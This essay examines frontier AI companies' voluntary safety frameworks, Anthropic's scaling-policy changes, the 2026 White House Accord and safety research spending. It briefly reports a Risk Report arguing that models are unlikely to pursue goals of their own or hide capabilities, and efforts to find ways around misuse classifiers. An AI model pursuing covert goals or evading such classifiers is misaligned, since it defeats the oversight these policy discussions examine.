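These scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. They describe the benchmark as aspirational, so 34% isn't a failing grade in the usual sense. The audit discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

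A framework's text is also a poor guide to conduct. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's audit, but AI Lab Watch, which also counted other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can do well in SaferAI's audit by writing a good framework and then ignoring it, or do badly despite good habits because its framework is vague. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

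They also found that six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. This is the clearest failure in either audit, because the promise was specific, had a deadline and required a public document. The six companies faced no legal consequences.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, also counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and notes that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary. Bengio chairs the report, so it isn't independent support for the paper.

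Neither audit compared the companies with others working under binding rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet about whether voluntary or compulsory rules work better for AI. The low scores show that companies could improve, but a badly drafted law could fail to produce most of that improvement.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's framework scored best in SaferAI's audit, so the company's record is a fairly generous test of self-governance. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause, but the promise had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how that clause changed. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024,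 it widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

The October 2024 revision also downgraded the test for autonomous replication, so that a model that passed would get more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it first chose, didn't require the stricter safeguards. It may well have been right. If so, a law that copied the 2023 test would have kept a bad trigger in force until the legislature amended it, and the company's freedom to change the test itself was a real advantage of voluntary rules. But that freedom also let the company decide that a restraint on its own conduct was unnecessary.

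The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards can't keep risks acceptable | No general promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of weights by states | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
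| A model that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such duty at this level |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A regulator would face the same problem, so it counts against the paper's automatic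 triggers as well as Anthropic's old policy.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act when models reached dangerous capabilities, but it found that the federal government had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were more than any single company could put in place. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

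Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was the race with rivals. It argued that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research, while the least careful companies set the pace. It also concluded, much as the paper does, that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. A sceptic could answer that any company would like to be free of an expensive promise. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to.

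Two promises to delay remain, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that plausibly account for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will hold such a model back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. In the earlier two-company example, Anthropic promises much less if B cuts corners than if B is careful, although the public would most want the promise when B cuts corners.

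### Was dropping the promise a mistake?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because pausing is costly for a company, it signals that the danger is serious, and a report admitting to high risk won't cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals later in 2026 partly address that criticism.

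They defend the change by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk of its own models. Admitting the problem openly seemed better to them. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

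This defence of Anthropic's honesty is persuasive, but it also supports much of the paper's case against relying on companies. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old policy. If they were right, the strongest promise in the industry's best-scoring framework had protected the public less than it appeared to. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a related admission in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself.

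Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it stated that it might pause in situations its written promises didn't cover. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it began to require public notice of every redaction, but it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees. None of the four revisions restored the general promise to pause.

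Anthropic paused anyway, at least in part, nine months after version 3.0. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November. This is good evidence that the company's caution didn't depend entirely on the old wording, but weaker evidence for self-governance in general, because Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends and a less cautious company in the same position could have carried on.

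### What self-governance achieved

The same history contains a decent case for voluntary rules. According to Anthropic, its if-then commitments led its engineers to build classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic began using these safeguards in May 2025, when no American law required them.

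Softer targets have also produced results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around those classifiers that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The deadline was January 2027, but according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but it had published the goal and the method of comparison in advance, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

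The promised Risk Reports are also appearing. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company makes eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a limitations section discusses how this could be wrong. This is close to the safety case that Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2024. The important difference is that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the argument is good enough, whereas Bengio and colleagues would give that decision to a government. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters, or if the Trust asks for it.

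Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say these served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic counts this as a success for the "race to the top", but governments deserve part of the credit, since many of the 11 published only after promising to do so at Seoul. The effect on legislation is better evidence for Anthropic's claim, because lawmakers found it easier to require frameworks once several companies had written them. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" gave voluntary commitments this role in 2024, as a stage before regulation, though the paper and Anthropic would differ over how long that stage should last.

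### The White House Accord and the evaluators inside companies

In the United States, the reliance on voluntary commitments has lasted into a second administration. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically sums up the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The accord is "morally binding", a phrase quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free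 Press Journal, 2026), and leaves room for federal legislation later.

The Accord now has deadlines, which the 2023 pledges never had. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be hired before the standards they should audit against are settled.

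Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

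These arrangements address some of the defects that the audits found. Wang and colleagues couldn't see how companies guarded their weights, and publishing the details might have helped thieves. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality can inspect the security and report only whether it is adequate. The Accord also calls for outside audits, which Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had barely offered; Stelling and colleagues gave each company just 10% for its promises on them. The right to publish, on which all 12 frameworks scored zero, now exists in a qualified form at two companies.

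Evaluators can also criticize the companies they evaluate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's Risk Reports. This is a healthy sign, since an evaluator that never objected would be of little use.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. An auditor also needs a limit to check against, and most companies haven't defined how much risk they will accept. If an auditor hired under the Accord finds a model too dangerous to release, the Accord imposes no legal penalty on the company for releasing it anyway. The Accord's six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 pledges, or any Chinese developer.

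## The call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety

Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they describe as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". They name nine research problems for the money, including understanding how large models reach decisions, testing for dangerous capabilities and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Another is reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect, so the proposal covers more than research on catastrophes.

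"Comparable" is a loose description. If a company's AI research budget is $9 billion, a third is $3 billion, half of the $6 billion left for everything else. Spending on safety and capabilities would match only if $3 billion of that remainder went to research that was neither.

The request is also voluntary, unlike the legal duties proposed elsewhere in the paper. It comes in the part about research, and the authors propose no regulator to check the share and no penalty for missing it. They therefore rely on voluntary action for funding, though they distrust it everywhere else. Two co-authors commented on the figure in the University of Oxford press release. Gillian Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, said AI labs spend far less on safety than on capabilities and that a third "should be the minimum". Frank Hutter, a machine learning professor at Freiburg, said the right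 regulation would give companies an economic incentive to shift resources towards safety.

Hutter's view fits the rest of the paper better, because competition discourages a company from spending on safety when its rivals don't. It also fits the main text's expectation that liability and safety cases will encourage investment. But a company that had to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it would spend whatever that took, perhaps a tenth of its research budget or half. So the one-third figure would be unnecessary if the regulation worked.

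### Papers, money and computing power

People often measure safety's share of AI research by publications, money or computing power, and the results can be very different. Suppose the company with the $9 billion budget spends $2 billion on researchers and $7 billion on computing. If its safety teams get 30% of the spending on researchers and 5% of the spending on computing, they get $950 million in all, or about 11% of the budget. The company could still truthfully say that 30% of its research payroll goes to safety. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of the money, while Hinton suggested 20 to 30% of the computing power in June 2024.

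The paper's own evidence is an estimate, citing two sources, that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by who cites whom and looked for groups devoted to robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want without writing the goal down directly). They found eight groups with 15,197 papers in total, out of more than 1.9 million on AI, and concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. The largest group was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as photos altered so that a program mistakes a school bus for an ostrich. Acharya later co-wrote the *Science* paper, so this source isn't independent of it.

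The second source is the *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that uses a trained model to pick out safety articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put safety's share of AI research at 2% for 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the data to 2023 and found that the yearly number of safety articles had more than quadrupled in five years, but their share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research had grown too.

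Newer counts are higher, partly because they cover different research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to about 1,300. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at generative AI and counted reliability along with safety. It found 255 such papers among 1,272 from companies (20%) and 438 among 3,140 from academia (14%).

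| Source | Research counted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI papers worldwide, three technical areas of safety | Under 1% |
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023, very broad definition of safety | About 2% |
| Silva | Ten leading conferences in 2025, safety of highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Company papers on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025, safety and reliability | 20% |

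The paper's estimate of 1–3% was a fair summary of what was known in early 2024, but it is too low for the leading conferences now. The growth doesn't cover everything the paper wants a third of AI research budgets to fund, which includes work on discrimination and privacy as well as safety. Silva classified that work separately, as ethics, and found that direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers.

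None of these counts measure what companies spend. A paper might require a few weeks of a student's time or a very expensive training run. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their safety work while keeping their best capabilities work secret, so the 20% for company papers probably overstates safety's share of their research.

No frontier company appears to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. The available estimates are rough and based on headcount. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of employees at one leading company, under 3% at two others, under 2% at a fourth, and under 1% at a fifth. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

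These figures understate safety's share of research because they are percentages of all staff, including salespeople and lawyers. If a quarter of a company's employees were researchers, a safety team of 5% of all staff would equal a fifth of the researchers. Arb Research also leaves out AI systems that do research, so headcounts will become less informative as companies automate more of the work. Even so, a company with under 1% of its staff working on safety is unlikely to be spending close to a third of its research budget on safety.

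### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a share of the company's computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

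OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. The day after the *Science* paper came out, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Kahn's half-dozen sources said that executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

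Kahn's sources were unnamed insiders, and some may have been angry with the company. But they risked losing shares in OpenAI by talking, and Leike said publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the 1–2% without the company's records, but there is strong evidence that the team got much less compute than it expected.

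OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already answered Leike in a post, thanking him and saying that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work. They described relying more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew quotes him. Neither man said in these statements how much computing power the team received.

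The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due 20, which would be only 4% of the total once the company had grown to 500 units. The paper's third doesn't shrink in this way, because it is a share of a budget that grows with the company.

OpenAI also never told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little until a large allocation in the last year. At 5% a year, the team would get 5 of the 100 units each year, which is 1% of the total once the company has 500. So we can't tell from the reported 1–2% how far OpenAI fell short unless we know which total it refers to. A usable promise would have specified the total, the yearly amount and someone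 outside the company to check them.

### Stretched labels and scarce researchers

A company could also reach a third by changing what it calls safety. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, researchers have no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field, and a lot of work is useful for both safety and sales. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became one of the main ways to make chatbots pleasant to use.

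Richard Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models a set of ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how closely that score correlated with results on safety tests. For many safety tests, the correlation was strong. More capable models generally did better on a well-known test of truthfulness, so a company could build a stronger model in the usual way and report the higher score as progress on safety. Scores on other tests, including some for bias and for telling users what they want to hear, were much less closely tied to capability.

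The best reply is that, according to the paper, companies can't solve its research problems simply by using more computing power to train bigger models. That suggests a rough test: work on a problem shouldn't count towards the third if the next, larger model would probably fix it without any special effort. Ren and colleagues similarly propose that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can separate from general capability by experiment. The test would exclude some useful work, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is often safer. It would also need an outside judge, because the company has an interest in the answer. Relabelling is less of a problem with a safety case, since the regulator looks at whether the model is safe and doesn't need to know which budget paid for the work.

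Another objection is that the field couldn't spend so much money well. A company that now spends 3% of its research budget on safety would have to spend about eleven times as much to reach a third. It can buy chips fairly quickly, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a rushed expansion could produce many weak papers. This is a good reason to phase in the increase over several years.

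A shortage of researchers and ideas would be a fairly weak reason to keep safety spending at its current level. OpenAI's Superalignment team already had both, and according to Kahn, a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious projects. By Silva's count, the number of safety papers at leading conferences has grown more than thirtyfold since 2020, so people are entering the field, although the count doesn't measure the papers' quality. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Both pay for results, so they waste less money if the research fails.

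### What would be worth spending?

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" gives no calculation for the one-third figure, and the only work it cites beside the number is a survey of unsolved technical problems. Deriving the figure would have required an estimate of how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford has tried to do this for society as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that can consume its income or use some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep spending until the last dollar buys no more in expected lives than it costs in lost consumption. His main case assumes that:

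- the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of it;
- a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part;
- an American life is worth $10 million, the usual figure in US government decisions, and future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones justifies such a large expense for a third of a percentage point by valuing the remaining life of an average American at about 120 years of consumption, even after allowing for the ten-year wait. Halving a 1% risk to that life is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of around 0.3% and gave up about 4% of its income.

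Jones admits that nobody knows the right inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with different ones, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The runs in which the best amount to spend was zero are directly relevant to whether the field can use the money. In a simplified version of the model, spending is worthwhile only if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of removing that risk. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. So someone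 who thinks money spent on safety research is mostly wasted can accept all of Jones's other assumptions and still reject his conclusion. Jones has no data on effectiveness and tries a wide range of values instead.

We also can't convert Jones's percentages into a share of a company's research budget. Gilson (2026), describing the work for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American national income at more than $310 billion a year. A third of the budget of the company that spends $9 billion would be $3 billion, so it would take more than a hundred such companies to reach 1%. Jones also counts anything that lowers the risk, which could include slowing AI down, and he doesn't say how companies and governments should split the spending. His model supports the claim that society should spend much more than it does, but it is equally consistent with companies giving a tenth, a third or two-thirds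 of their research budgets.

In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. A company couldn't avoid that tax by giving its researchers new job titles, but officials would still have to decide which research to fund.
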